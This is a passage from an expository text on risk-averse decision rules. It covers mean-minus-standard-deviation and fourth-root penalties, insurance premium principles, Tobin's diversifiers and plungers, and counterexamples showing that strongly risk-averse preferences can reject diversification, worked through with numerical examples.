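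The rule rewards spreading money over many tickets, which can make them acceptable. A single one-in-ten ticket with a prize of 100 has mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so it is worth −20 and the rule rejects it even as a gift. A tenth share in each of ten independent tickets of this kind has the same mean but a standard deviation of 30/√10, or about 9.5, so it is worth about 0.5.

Engineers use the same combination when they choose designs by cost. In *Risk Measures in Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar and Royset include, as one option among several, measuring the risk of a random cost by its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They note that this measure is convex, which promotes diversification, but that it can rate one cost as riskier than another that is higher in every outcome. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar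 (2007) finds the measure appealing as a safety margin because it keeps the expected cost well below the limit instead of just at it. But he considers it a major flaw that the measure does not satisfy coherency, a set of conditions that includes monotonicity.

First-order aversion can occur without this flaw. Epstein and Zin use Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which changes the probabilities instead of subtracting a penalty. For a payoff with two possible amounts, it gives exactly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but the multiple depends on the odds. In one version, the weight on the worse amount is the square root of its probability. The multiple is then about 0.41 for even odds and about 0.16 for the one-in-ten ticket, which is worth about 5.1 when the prize is 100.

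### The same formula as an insurance premium

Actuaries have used the same formula to set insurance premiums. Under what Denneberg calls the standard deviation principle, an insurer charges E[C] + k SD(C) to cover a random claim C. An insurer that owes C has the payoff −C, whose value under the rule is −E[C] − k SD(C), so the premium exactly compensates the insurer. The premium for covering a given share of a claim is that share of the full premium.

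The free ticket has a counterpart here. With k = 1, the premium for a claim of 100 that arises with probability 0.9 is 90 + 30 = 120, which is more than the claim can cost. Denneberg lists this among the faults of the principle. This fault matters little when k is small. At k = 0.005, for example, the premium exceeds the largest claim only if the claim's probability is above 99.997 percent.

That value of k comes from an example in Feldblum's *Risk Loads for Insurers*, which describes how the Insurance Services Office, a US rate-making bureau, calculated the charge for risk in liability insurance. The bureau used the variance until the mid-1980s, then switched to the standard deviation. Feldblum compares a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss with a 0.1 percent chance of a $1,000,000 loss. Both have an expected loss of $1,000, but the standard deviations are $9,950 and $31,607, and the premiums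 before expenses are $1,050 and $1,158. The second policy's charge for risk is about three times the first's, and under the variance it would be about ten times. Feldblum sees no reason in principle to prefer either measure, and objects that neither determines how large the total charge should be.

Convexity also affects premiums when insurers divide a claim. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and an insurer pays the first unit and a reinsurer pays the second. With k = 1, the premium for the whole claim is about 1.82, but the premiums for the two parts add up to about 1.94. Although the parts never move in opposite directions, they are not perfectly correlated, so the standard deviation of the whole claim is less than the sum of the parts' standard deviations. Denneberg regards this as a drawback because reinsurance contracts commonly split claims this way.

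Pooling many policies has a much larger effect. For the first of Feldblum's policies, the standard deviation is 9.95 times the expected loss. For two such independent policies combined, it is about 7.04 times the expected loss, and for a hundred it is slightly less than the expected loss. Feldblum therefore argues that a large insurer should worry more about misjudging the probability of claims than about chance variation in them. If the true chance of a loss is 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, every policy has a higher expected cost than the insurer assumed, and selling more policies does not average out the error.

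## Mean minus the fourth root of variance

With p = 1/4 and k = 1 the rule is

V(X) = E[X] − Var(X)^(1/4) = E[X] − √SD(X),

since the fourth root of the variance is the square root of the standard deviation. Someone who subtracts the standard deviation itself is indifferent between X, Y and every mix of the two. With the smaller power, that indifference turns into a dislike of mixing. He and colleagues use the rule to show that a strongly risk-averse person need not want to diversify, even between antimonotonic payoffs.

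Like the rest of the family, the rule is strongly risk averse, because a spread never lowers the variance and so never lowers the penalty. The earlier spread of Y, which pays 1, 2 or 4, has a penalty of about 1.107 and a value of about 0.893, while Y has a value of 1.

### The reference pair

The equal mix of X and Y, which pays 1 or 2, has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so

V = 1.5 − √0.5 ≈ 0.793.

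X and Y are each worth 1, so the mix is worse than both. Every other mix is also worse than both. With a fraction w in Y, the mean is 1 + w and the standard deviation is w, so the value is 1 + w − √w. This is below 1 for every w strictly between 0 and 1, because √w is then larger than w. The worst mix has a quarter of the money in Y and is worth 0.75.

The coin toss between X and Y has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so it is worth about 0.569. The mix is better than the coin toss, as strong risk aversion requires, but the coin toss is so much worse than X and Y that the mix can still be worse than both of them.

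A smaller k shrinks the loss from mixing but does not remove it. A sure amount c ties with a payoff that has standard deviation s and mean c + k√s. Putting a fraction w in the risky payoff and the rest in the sure amount gives a value of c − k√s(√w − w), which is below c for any positive k.

The equal mix also never pays less than X, and half the time it pays 1 more. Ranking it below X therefore violates monotonicity, so this example leaves open whether a monotone rule could be strongly risk averse and still penalize mixing.

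### What halving a risk achieves

Moving half of the money from Y to X gives up 0.5 of expected return, whatever the penalty. The powers differ in how much penalty the move saves:

| Power p | Penalty on Y | Penalty on the equal mix | Penalty saved | Value of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.793 |

Halving the holding of Y halves the standard deviation. At p = 1/4, this reduces the penalty only by a factor of √2, and the reduction is smaller than the lost return. For an investor who holds only X, the first units of risk raise the penalty the most. Putting 1 percent of the money in Y already adds 0.1 to the penalty, and putting a quarter in adds 0.5. Moving the remaining three quarters adds only another 0.5 and brings three times as much extra return as the first quarter did.

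An equal mix can also be built in two steps, by adding the payoffs and then halving the total. Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, use these steps, merging and downsizing, to explain what convexity requires of a measure of risk. Under the fourth-root rule, merging never lowers the total value. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, so the penalty on a sum is at most the sum of the separate penalties. X + Y pays 2 or 4 and is worth 3 − 1 = 2, the same as the separate values combined. Downsizing causes the loss, because half of X + Y is worth only 0.793.

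Castagnoli and colleagues call a measure of risk ρ star-shaped if ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for every λ > 1, so that a position's risk grows at least in proportion to its size. Every convex measure in their setting has this property. A measure is subadditive if the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, and they prove that a monotone subadditive measure is convex exactly when it is star-shaped. The fourth-root rule is not monotone, but it also shows that a subadditive measure need not be convex. If −V(X) measures the risk of X, it is subadditive but neither star-shaped nor convex.

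*Risk measures beyond frictionless markets* (2021) treats subadditivity, convexity and quasiconvexity as different ways to express the principle of diversification. Quasiconvexity requires that a mix be no riskier than the riskier of its parts, and the reference pair violates it. Whether this rule rewards diversification therefore depends on which property is meant. A person who follows the rule is content to add one whole risk to another, but may object to holding a fraction of each.

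The same person objects to sharing a risk. The economist Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* that an insurer reduces its total risk by subdividing it. Suppose two people who both follow the fourth-root rule split Y equally. Each half has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 and is worth 0.293, so the two halves together are worth 0.586, compared with 1 for the whole. The total would stay at 1 under mean minus standard deviation and rise to 1.5 under mean minus variance.

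### A mix of two risky payoffs

A constant is independent of every payoff, so the reference pair also shows, as He and colleagues note, that strong risk aversion does not make a person want to mix independent payoffs. This result does not depend on using a sure payoff, which is not what people usually have in mind when they talk about independent risks.

Toss two separate fair coins. Let P pay 0.09 or 0.11 depending on the first coin, and let Q pay 0 or 2 depending on the second. P has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01, so it is worth 0.1 − √0.01 = 0. Q has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is also worth 0. Their equal mix has mean 0.55 and variance (0.0001 + 1)/4 = 0.250025, which gives

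V ≈ 0.55 − 0.707 = −0.157.

The mix pays at least 0.045 in every state, yet the rule ranks it below receiving nothing.

Hedging barely helps. If a single coin decides both payoffs, so that P pays 0.11 exactly when Q pays 0, the two are antimonotonic. The mix then pays 0.055 or 1.045. Its standard deviation falls only from about 0.500 to 0.495, and its value is still about −0.154, because P varies too little to offset much of Q's variation.

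### How unequal the risks must be

P and Q have very different standard deviations. To find out how much difference is needed, take two independent payoffs that are both worth c, with standard deviations a and b, where a is the smaller and b is positive. Their means must be c + √a and c + √b. Put a fraction w in the riskier payoff and x = 1 − w in the safer one, and let r = √(a/b). The mix has mean c + √b(xr + w) and standard deviation b√(x²r⁴ + w²). It is therefore worth at least c exactly when

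(xr + w)⁴ ≥ x²r⁴ + w².

Since x + w = 1, the right side can be multiplied by (x + w)² without changing it. Expanding both sides and subtracting then leaves

xw[2r³(2 − r)x² + (6r² − r⁴ − 1)xw + 2(2r − 1)w²] ≥ 0.

For an equal mix, x = w, and the condition becomes

−3r⁴ + 4r³ + 6r² + 4r − 3 ≥ 0.

The coefficients are symmetric, so dividing by r² and writing u = r + 1/r reduces this to 3u² − 4u − 12 ≤ 0. The boundary is at u = (2 + 2√10)/3 ≈ 2.775, which gives r ≈ 0.426 and a/b = r² ≈ 0.181. The rule therefore ranks an equal mix of two independent, equally valued risks below either risk alone when the smaller standard deviation is less than about 18 percent of the larger. The constant k cancels, so the threshold is the same for every k.

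With the larger standard deviation set to 1 and k = 1, the equal mix changes the value as follows:

| Smaller standard deviation | Gain or loss from the equal mix |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.207 |
| 0.01 | −0.157 |
| 0.1 | −0.051 |
| 0.2 | +0.010 |
| 0.5 | +0.106 |
| 1 | +0.159 |

Unequal weights raise the threshold to 25 percent. If r is at least 1/2, none of the three terms in the square brackets is negative, so no mix is punished. If r is below 1/2, the last term is negative, and it outweighs the others when x is small enough. A person who holds only the riskier payoff then loses by moving a little money into the safer one. For example, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, the equal mix gains 0.010, but a mix with 70 percent in the riskier payoff loses 0.004.

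Correlation shifts the threshold as well. When two payoffs are perfectly correlated, the equal mix has the average of their standard deviations. The square root of an average exceeds the average of the square roots unless the two numbers are the same, so the rule punishes the mix whenever the standard deviations differ at all. When the correlation is −1, the equal mix has standard deviation (b − a)/2, and it loses if

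√((b − a)/2) > (√a + √b)/2.

Squaring and cancelling the common factor √a + √b reduces this to √b > 3√a. So the rule penalizes an equal mix if the smaller standard deviation is less than a ninth of the larger, even when the movements are perfectly opposed.

### Mixes that remain attractive

Mixing payoffs with equal means and equal variances never lowers their value under this rule, or under any other rule in the family. The gains can be large, but they build slowly as more payoffs are added. An equal mix of n independent copies of Y has standard deviation 1/√n and is worth 2 − n^(−1/4), which is about 1.16 for two copies, 1.5 for sixteen and 1.68 for a hundred. Under mean minus standard deviation, the mix of a hundred copies is worth 1.9.

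In the special case of identically distributed payoffs, Chateauneuf and Lakhnati prove that liking all mixes of the payoffs is equivalent to strong risk aversion. Their theorem assumes that more money is always strictly better, which rules out the fourth-root penalty. A proof by He and colleagues does not need that assumption, so the equivalence applies here. They also show that it is enough to check exchangeable pairs, whose joint probabilities stay the same when the two payoffs are swapped.

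Part of their argument is to average a payoff with a copy that has the same distribution but runs in the opposite order across the states. This at least halves the gap between the highest and lowest amounts. Repeating the step brings the payoff as close as one likes to its mean, so a person who welcomes every step must like the sure mean at least as much as the original payoff.

Suppose a payoff yields 3, 0 and 0 in three equally likely states. Its reversed copy yields 0, 0 and 3, and the average of the two yields 1.5, 0 and 1.5. Averaging that payoff with a rearranged copy of itself gives 0.75 in two states and 1.5 in the third. The mean is 1 throughout, while the variance falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.125. Under the fourth-root rule, the value rises from −0.189 to 0.159 and then to 0.405, and it approaches 1 as the averaging continues.

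If a mix of equally valued payoffs removes all risk, it is worth at least as much as each of them, even when their means and variances differ. De Giorgi and Mahmoud call a taste for such mixes a preference for sure diversification. The mix pays the weighted average of the payoffs' means, and each mean is at least the common value because the penalty is never negative. For example, a payoff of 7 when Y pays 1 and −1 when Y pays 3 has mean 3 and variance 16, so it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as Y. One fifth of it plus four fifths of Y pays 2.2 for sure.

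### Small and large stakes

A free coin flip that pays 1 or nothing has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Its value is 0.5 − √0.5 ≈ −0.207, so a person who follows the rule would pay to avoid the flip. With a prize of z, the value is z/2 − √(z/2). The value is lowest, at −0.25, for a prize of 0.5, rises to zero for a prize of 2, and is about 0.586 for a prize of 4.

More generally, a gamble with mean m > 0 and standard deviation s, played at α times its original size, is worth αm − √(αs), which is positive exactly when α > s/m². The risk premium √(αs) has an infinite slope at α = 0, so aversion to very small risks is even stronger than under mean minus standard deviation. But the mean grows faster than the premium, so any gamble with a positive mean becomes acceptable at a large enough scale.

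The bet that wins 1.2 or loses 1 with equal chance was acceptable only at small scales under mean minus variance, and at no scale under mean minus standard deviation. With the fourth-root penalty and k = 1, a person with no other risks accepts it only above a scale of 110, at which they would win 132 or lose 110. At a scale of one million, they could lose a million, but the penalty is only about 1,049, compared with a mean gain of 100,000.

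Repetition has a similar effect. Samuelson described people who refuse a single favourable bet but agree to a long enough series of them, and thought they were misapplying the law of large numbers. A person who follows the fourth-root rule behaves this way. The value of n independent rounds of the bet is 0.1n − n^(1/4)√1.1, which first becomes positive at n = 23. With mean minus variance, each round adds −1.11, so no number of rounds is acceptable.

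Whether a stake is small depends on k and on the unit of money. Because k is measured in the square root of that unit, a person who switches from dollars to cents must multiply k by 10 to keep the same ranking. If k stayed at 1, the flip for one dollar, which is unwelcome when measured in dollars, would be worth about 43 cents when measured in cents.

Changing k moves the threshold but not the pattern. The pattern conflicts with a principle that Castagnoli and colleagues derive from star-shapedness: reducing an acceptable position cannot make it unacceptable. Under the fourth-root rule, a free flip for 4 is acceptable but a quarter of it is not. They find that virtually all monotone risk measures in use satisfy the principle, and some of the reasons are practical. A large position can be hard to sell, which adds a risk that a small one lacks. They cite work by Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan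 on clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade and collect deposits against default. To cover the cost of selling off a failed trader's holdings, those deposits must grow faster than the position. The fourth-root penalty grows more slowly, only doubling when a position quadruples.

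## Choosing between cash and bonds: Tobin's plungers

In *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958), the economist James Tobin asked why anyone holds cash when government bonds pay interest and cash pays none. Textbooks, following John Maynard Keynes, drew the demand for cash as a curve that falls smoothly as the interest rate rises. As Tobin read Keynes, each investor is sure what the interest rate will be in a year. Investors who expect bond prices to fall by more than the interest they pay hold only cash, and everyone else holds only bonds. The curve is smooth because investors disagree about the future rate. Tobin wanted a theory in which one person could hold both assets, and he based it on aversion to risk.

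Tobin's bonds are consols, which pay a fixed income forever and never default. Their price falls when interest rates rise, so the holder may make a capital gain or loss, which he assumed averages zero. Suppose the bonds yield r, and the standard deviation of the gain is s per unit invested. If an investor puts a share w of the balance in bonds and the rest in cash, the balance's return has mean wr and standard deviation ws. The investor cannot borrow or sell bonds short, so w lies between 0 and 1.

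On a graph of mean against standard deviation, these portfolios form a straight line from the origin, which is all cash, to (s, r), which is all bonds. The slope r/s is the extra expected return for each extra unit of risk.

### Diversifiers and plungers

An indifference curve on this graph joins the combinations of standard deviation and mean that an investor likes equally. If the investor subtracts a penalty h(σ) from the mean, where σ is the standard deviation, the combinations worth c satisfy mean = c + h(σ). Each curve is therefore the graph of h shifted up by c, and the investor prefers higher curves.

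A risk-averse person's indifference curves slope upwards. Tobin divided such people into two types. A diversifier's curves get steeper as risk grows, so he requires more extra return for each further unit of risk than for the one before. A plunger's curves are straight or get flatter. Mean minus variance gives parabolas, so it describes a diversifier. Mean minus standard deviation gives straight lines, and mean minus the fourth root of variance gives curves that start vertical and then flatten, so both describe plungers.

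The investor chooses the point on the portfolio line that reaches the highest curve. A steepening curve can touch the line partway along, and the investor then holds both assets. With a flattening curve, the best point is always at one end of the line.

### Three penalties

The returns below are fractions of the balance, so 2 percent is 0.02. With k = 1, mean minus variance values the portfolio at wr − w²s². This is highest at

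w = r/(2s²),

or at w = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With r = 0.02 and s = 0.2, the share in bonds is 0.02/0.08, or 25 percent. It rises in proportion to the interest rate and reaches the whole balance at 8 percent.

Suppose an investor puts a share w of their wealth in bonds, with expected return r and standard deviation s, and the rest in cash, which returns nothing. The mean minus k standard deviations is then w(r − ks). This is proportional to w, so the investor holds only cash if r is below ks and only bonds if r is above it. If r equals ks, every split is equally good. With s = 0.2, the investor switches from cash to bonds at an expected return of 20 percent if k = 1 and 2 percent if k = 0.1.

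With a penalty of 0.1 times the fourth root of variance, the value is

wr − 0.1√(ws).

This curve is convex in w, so its highest value is at w = 0 or w = 1. All cash is worth 0 and all bonds are worth r − 0.1√s. With s = 0.2, the investor jumps from all cash to all bonds when r reaches about 4.5 percent. At that rate, all cash and all bonds are equally good and every mix is worse, as with the reference pair. The worst mix, with a quarter of the balance in bonds, is as bad as a certain loss of 1.1 percent of the balance. At 6 percent, all bonds are clearly better than all cash, but any mix with less than about 56 percent in bonds is worse than all cash.

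The table gives the best share in bonds when s = 0.2:

| Interest rate | Mean minus variance | Mean minus 0.1 × standard deviation | Mean minus 0.1 × fourth root of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 25% | any share | 0 |
| 4% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 5% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A population of plungers could still produce the smooth curve for total cash demand found in textbooks. If k varied from person to person, they would switch between cash and bonds at different interest rates, much as Keynes's investors do. Only the individual portfolios would differ from those of diversifiers, because each plunger would hold all cash or all bonds.

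Taxes also affect the two types differently. Tobin considered a 50 percent tax on interest and capital gains, with full relief for losses. The tax halves both the mean and the standard deviation of the return on bonds, so a diversifier can restore the original position by holding twice as many. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the mean-variance investor raises the share in bonds from 25 to 50 percent. An investor who subtracts 0.1 standard deviations still switches at 2 percent, because the tax halves both the mean and the penalty. Under the fourth-root penalty, halving the standard deviation cuts the penalty by only 29 percent, so the interest rate at which the investor switches rises from 4.5 to 6.3 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the tax would move this investor entirely from bonds to cash.

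### Why expected utility leaves no room for plungers

Tobin argued that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility cannot be a plunger: "All risk-averters are diversifiers; plungers do not exist." Suppose the return on every portfolio can be written as μ + σz, where μ is its mean, σ is its standard deviation, and z is a random number with the same distribution for all portfolios. Take two different points on one indifference curve and the point halfway between them. For each value of z, the return at the halfway point is the average of the returns at the other two. The person values those two points equally, so strictly concave utility makes the halfway point better than either. The indifference curve must therefore pass below the halfway point, which means that it steepens.

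McCulloch (2008) points out in *Mean-Scale Indifference Curves* that this holds only when the horizontal axis shows the standard deviation. The curves still slope upwards when drawn against variance, but they can bend either way. For example, an investor who maximises the mean minus the variance is a diversifier, but has curves that are straight lines on these axes.

Tobin also found that these expected-utility curves are flat where risk is zero, so the investor buys at least some bonds whenever r is positive. De Giorgi and Mahmoud describe a more general version that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1965. An expected-utility maximiser choosing between a safe and a risky asset buys some of the risky one if its expected value exceeds its price, and sells it short if the price is higher. A plunger, by contrast, may hold only cash even when bonds have a positive expected return.

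With quadratic utility, u(x) = 2cx − x², the same conclusion holds for return distributions of any shape, provided that no return exceeds c, the point beyond which utility falls. Expected utility is constant wherever σ² + (c − μ)² is constant, so the indifference curves are arcs of circles centred on the vertical axis at height c. Where μ < c, they rise and steepen as σ increases.

Johnstone and Lindley reach the same circles without assuming any utility function. They suppose that an investor judges payoffs only by mean and standard deviation, and that an investor indifferent between two payoffs is equally happy with a coin toss between them, whatever the odds. The means and standard deviations of these coin tosses then trace an arc of a circle. For the reference pair, the circle is centred at mean 2 and has radius 1. The fair coin toss has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so it lies on the circle,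 since 0.75 + 0.5² = 1. A plunger's indifference curves are straight or flattening, so they are not arcs of this kind. A plunger who ranks all payoffs by mean and standard deviation therefore cannot be indifferent between two equally ranked payoffs and every coin toss between them.

Tobin left open the possibility that plungers' preferences come from something other than expected utility. Dekel later constructed risk-averse preferences of this kind in which more money is always better.

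### Feldstein's objection

Tobin's argument does not hold for every family of distributions that the mean and standard deviation fully determine, though he wrote as if it did. Martin Feldstein (1969) showed this in *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection*, with an example that Boyle and Conniffe (2005) recount in *When does 'All Eggs in One Risky Basket' Make Sense?*. In the example, final wealth is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), and the investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth. The mean and standard deviation fully determine a lognormal distribution, and logarithmic utility is strictly concave, but the indifference curves do not steepen everywhere.

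The calculation is short. Expected utility equals

ln μ − ½ ln(1 + σ²/μ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of final wealth. The combinations as good as a sure amount c therefore satisfy σ² = μ⁴/c² − μ². Differentiating twice shows that the curve steepens until σ reaches μ/√2, or about 71 percent of the mean, and flattens from there on. Tobin's proof fails here because lognormal distributions with different ratios of σ to μ have different shapes. They cannot all be written as μ + σz with the same z.

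Joram Mayshar replied in 1978 that these curves have no bearing on the choice between cash and a bond. As Boyle and Conniffe explain, a mix of cash and a lognormal asset is not lognormal, so the curves do not describe the investor's options. Every mix depends on the same risky asset, so its return can be written as μ + σz, with the same z for every mix. Tobin's argument then holds for any distribution of the bond's return. The reply settles the matter for cash and one risky asset, but not for choices among assets whose return distributions have different shapes.

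Feldstein also showed that an investor with logarithmic utility could easily put everything in the risky asset. Let one unit of money in the asset grow to an amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The investor holds no cash if

μ > 1 + σ²/μ².

With an expected return of 5 percent, this holds for any standard deviation up to about 23 percent. Feldstein also called this plunging, but it differs from Tobin's. If the asset gradually became riskier, this investor would move into cash little by little, whereas Tobin's plunger would at some point sell everything.

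Jack Meyer objected in 1987 that the result came from an implicit ban on borrowing. Boyle and Conniffe reject this, and the case of logarithmic utility gives a reason to agree with them. A lognormal return can come arbitrarily close to zero, so any borrowing to buy more of the asset brings some chance of ruin. Ruin is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, so an investor with that utility would not borrow even if allowed to.

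Boyle and Conniffe find that relative risk aversion matters more. It measures how strongly a person dislikes risks of a given size in proportion to wealth. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. For any constant level R, the condition for holding no cash becomes μ > (1 + σ²/μ²)^R. With an expected return of 5 percent and R = 2.5, the investor keeps some cash once the standard deviation exceeds about 15 percent. From US share returns for 1881–1999, they estimate that R would have to be at least about 2.5 to explain why fund managers always keep some money in safe assets.

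### Plunging and refusing to diversify

A plunger may still want to diversify. Suppose two bonds have uncorrelated gains, each with a mean of 1.8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. An investor who values a portfolio at its mean gain minus 0.1 times its standard deviation values either bond at 0.018 − 0.02 = −0.002, and would hold only cash if offered just one of them. An equal mix of the two has a standard deviation of about 14.1 percent and is worth about 0.004, so the same investor puts the whole balance in the mix. The investor would do the same at any correlation below 0.62. With 17 uncorrelated bonds, a yield of 0.5 percent would be enough.

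Tobin showed that several risky assets can be treated as one. As long as the investor holds some cash, the best mix of risky assets is the one that gives the portfolio line its steepest slope, regardless of the amount of cash. In the example, mixing the two bonds raises the slope from 0.09 to about 0.127. An investor who subtracts k standard deviations from the mean moves from all cash to all bonds when this slope exceeds k. Diversifying among the bonds therefore makes the investor more likely to plunge into them.

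The fourth-root investor also gains from mixing two such bonds, because they have the same mean and variance. The mix lowers the interest rate at which this investor switches out of cash, from about 4.5 to 3.8 percent.

Tobin's diversifier must strictly prefer to diversify, which Dekel's definition does not require. Dekel does require the preference to cover mixes of risky assets, whereas some other authors consider only mixes of a risky asset and a safe one. Under Dekel's definition, the investor who subtracts the standard deviation from the mean has a preference for diversification, even though Tobin would call that investor a plunger.

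### What an undiversified portfolio reveals

People do sometimes put all their money in a single asset. Chambers and Gerasimou (2024), in *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility*, looked at two experiments in which subjects divided a budget between assets that each paid off in only one state of the world. In one, 45 percent of the 207 subjects put everything in a single asset at least once, and 11 percent did so in at least half of their 22 decisions. In the other, 51 percent of the 93 subjects did so at least once in 50 decisions.

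We can learn little about attitudes to risk from such choices. Suppose a strictly risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who assigns every state a positive probability could have made some finite set of these all-or-nothing choices. Chambers and Gerasimou prove that people with the same beliefs who were neutral to risk, or who liked it, could have made the same choices, as could people with exponential or quadratic utility. This is because a risk-averse person bets everything on one state only if its probability is high relative to its price, and the same bet then has the highest expected value.

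They illustrate this with three choices between two states, which the subject believes to have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4:

| Price of a claim on state 1 | Price of a claim on state 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 claims on state 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 claims on state 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 claims on state 2 |

Each claim pays 1 if its state occurs. In the first choice, the budget of 100 could have bought 20 claims on each state, which would guarantee 20, but the subject chose a one-in-four chance of 100, which has mean 25. A risk-neutral person would choose the same. So would someone who subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, for any k up to about 0.115, or someone who subtracts k times the variance, for any k up to about 0.0013. Either of these last two people would also make the other two choices. The data therefore fit one of Tobin's plungers and one of his diversifiers equally well.

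Watching an investor switch between cash and bonds would reveal more only if we knew the investor's beliefs. The fourth-root investor moves from all cash to all bonds at an interest rate of about 4.5 percent. One of Keynes's investors, who is indifferent to risk but certain that the rate will be about 4.7 percent in a year, would also switch at about 4.5 percent.

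## A counterexample in which more money is always better

Dekel showed that a rule can always rank more money higher and be strongly risk averse, and still rank some mixes below the payoffs they combine. The fourth-root rule also ranks some mixes this way, but it sometimes ranks a payoff lower when free money is added, so it leaves open whether one fault causes both.

### Two scores for each payoff

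The rule gives a payoff two scores, its expected utility under a function v and its mean, and combines them as

D(X) = g(E[v(X)]) + g(E[X]).

Both v and g are increasing, and v is concave. If one payoff is at least as high as another in every state, both of its scores are at least as high, and so is its value of D. A mean-preserving spread does not change the mean and, because v is concave, cannot raise the utility score. So D is monotone and strongly risk averse whatever the curvature of g.

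The construction starts with a gamble G and a safer payoff S. G has the higher mean, but some increasing concave v gives S the higher expected utility. Multiplying v by a positive constant and adding another constant changes neither fact, and the two constants can be chosen so that

E[v(S)] = E[G] and E[v(G)] = E[S].

S and G then have the same two scores in opposite order, so they are equally valued for every g.

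A mix with nearly all of the money in G and the rest in S has a mean slightly below E[G]. Its utility score is close to that of G, which is also below E[G]. Both scores of the mix are therefore below E[G], which is the top score of both S and G. If g is steep enough, the ranking depends almost entirely on the top score, and the mix is worse than either S or G.

### A numerical instance

Let S be 0.36 for sure, and let G be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The expected square root is 0.6 for S and 0.5 for G, while the means are 0.36 and 0.5. Setting v(x) = a√x + b, the two conditions are 0.6a + b = 0.5 and 0.5a + b = 0.36, which give

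v(x) = 1.4√x − 0.34.

Let g(t) = exp(40t), so raising a score by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 55. The last column of the table gives the sure amount that is as good as each payoff.

| Share in G | Amounts | Utility score | Mean | D, in units of exp(20) | Sure equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.500 | 0.360 | 1.00 | 0.360 |
| 50% | 0.18 or 0.68 | 0.534 | 0.430 | 3.99 | 0.390 |
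| 75% | 0.09 or 0.84 | 0.512 | 0.465 | 1.83 | 0.373 |
| 90% | 0.036 or 0.936 | 0.470 | 0.486 | 0.87 | 0.357 |
| 100% | 0 or 1 | 0.360 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.360 |

The 90 percent mix is worse than both payoffs because neither of its scores reaches 0.5. The equal mix has a lower mean, but it reduces risk enough to raise the utility score above 0.5, so it is better than both. The failure depends on the weights, since mixes with up to 86 percent in G are better than both S and G, while those with 87 to 99.9 percent are worse than both.

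The exponential makes these differences look larger than they are. Even the worst mix, with about 93 percent in G, is as good as a sure payoff of 0.356, about 1 percent less than S. The failure also occurs only when g is steep. With g(t) = exp(20t), the 90 percent mix is better than both payoffs, at 1.31 against 1.06 in units of exp(10).

### A pair for which every mix is worse

Chateauneuf and Lakhnati give a simpler rule of the same kind, E[u(X)] + f(E[X]), with u increasing and concave and f increasing and convex. It is monotone and strongly risk averse for the same reasons as D.

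The paper's two payoffs depend on the same fair coin toss. The first pays 0 on tails and 4 on heads, and the second pays 1 on tails and 2 on heads. The utility function u takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and is linear between these points. For payoffs that are never negative, f(t) = t²/7 is enough, and it is less steep near the larger mean than the paper's f. The first payoff has expected utility 1 and mean 2, so its value is 1 + 4/7 = 11/7. The second has expected utility 1.25 and mean 1.5, so its value is 1.25 + 2.25/7, which is also 11/7.

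A mix with a fraction α in the second payoff pays α on tails and 4 − 2α on heads. Its expected utility is 1 + α/4 and its mean is 2 − α/2, so its value is

1 + α/4 + (2 − α/2)²/7 = 11/7 − α(1 − α)/28.

For this person, every mix of the two payoffs is worse than either payoff alone. The payoffs are perfectly correlated, so mixing them offers no hedge. Moving money into the safer one reduces risk, but this person loses more from the lower mean than they gain from the lower risk.

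### Mixing payoffs and mixing probabilities

A function is quasiconcave if its value at a mixture is never below the lower of its values at the two ingredients. Payoffs have two kinds of mixture, so there are two conditions. Write T for a toss that gives X with probability λ and otherwise Y, using a coin independent of both. A rule V is

- quasiconcave in payoffs if V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) is at least the smaller of V(X) and V(Y);
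- quasiconcave in probabilities if V(T) is at least the smaller of V(X) and V(Y).

Both conditions must hold for all X, Y and λ. Concavity is stronger because its lower bound is the weighted average of V(X) and V(Y) rather than the smaller of the two.

For continuous preferences that strictly prefer more money, Chateauneuf and Lakhnati prove that quasiconcavity in payoffs is equivalent to a preference for diversification. Quasiconcavity in probabilities concerns a different act, which Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, describe as adding a risk factor. The two properties can differ. Variance is convex in payoffs but concave in probabilities, as Wang and Wu (2022) point out in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, so mean minus variance is concave in payoffs and convex in probabilities.

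D is also convex in probabilities when g is convex. Under a toss, each score is the weighted average of the two original scores, and the value of a convex g at an average is at most the average of its values. In the example above, measured in units of exp(20), a fair toss between S and G is worth only 0.12, and a toss that gives G nine times in ten is worth 0.58.

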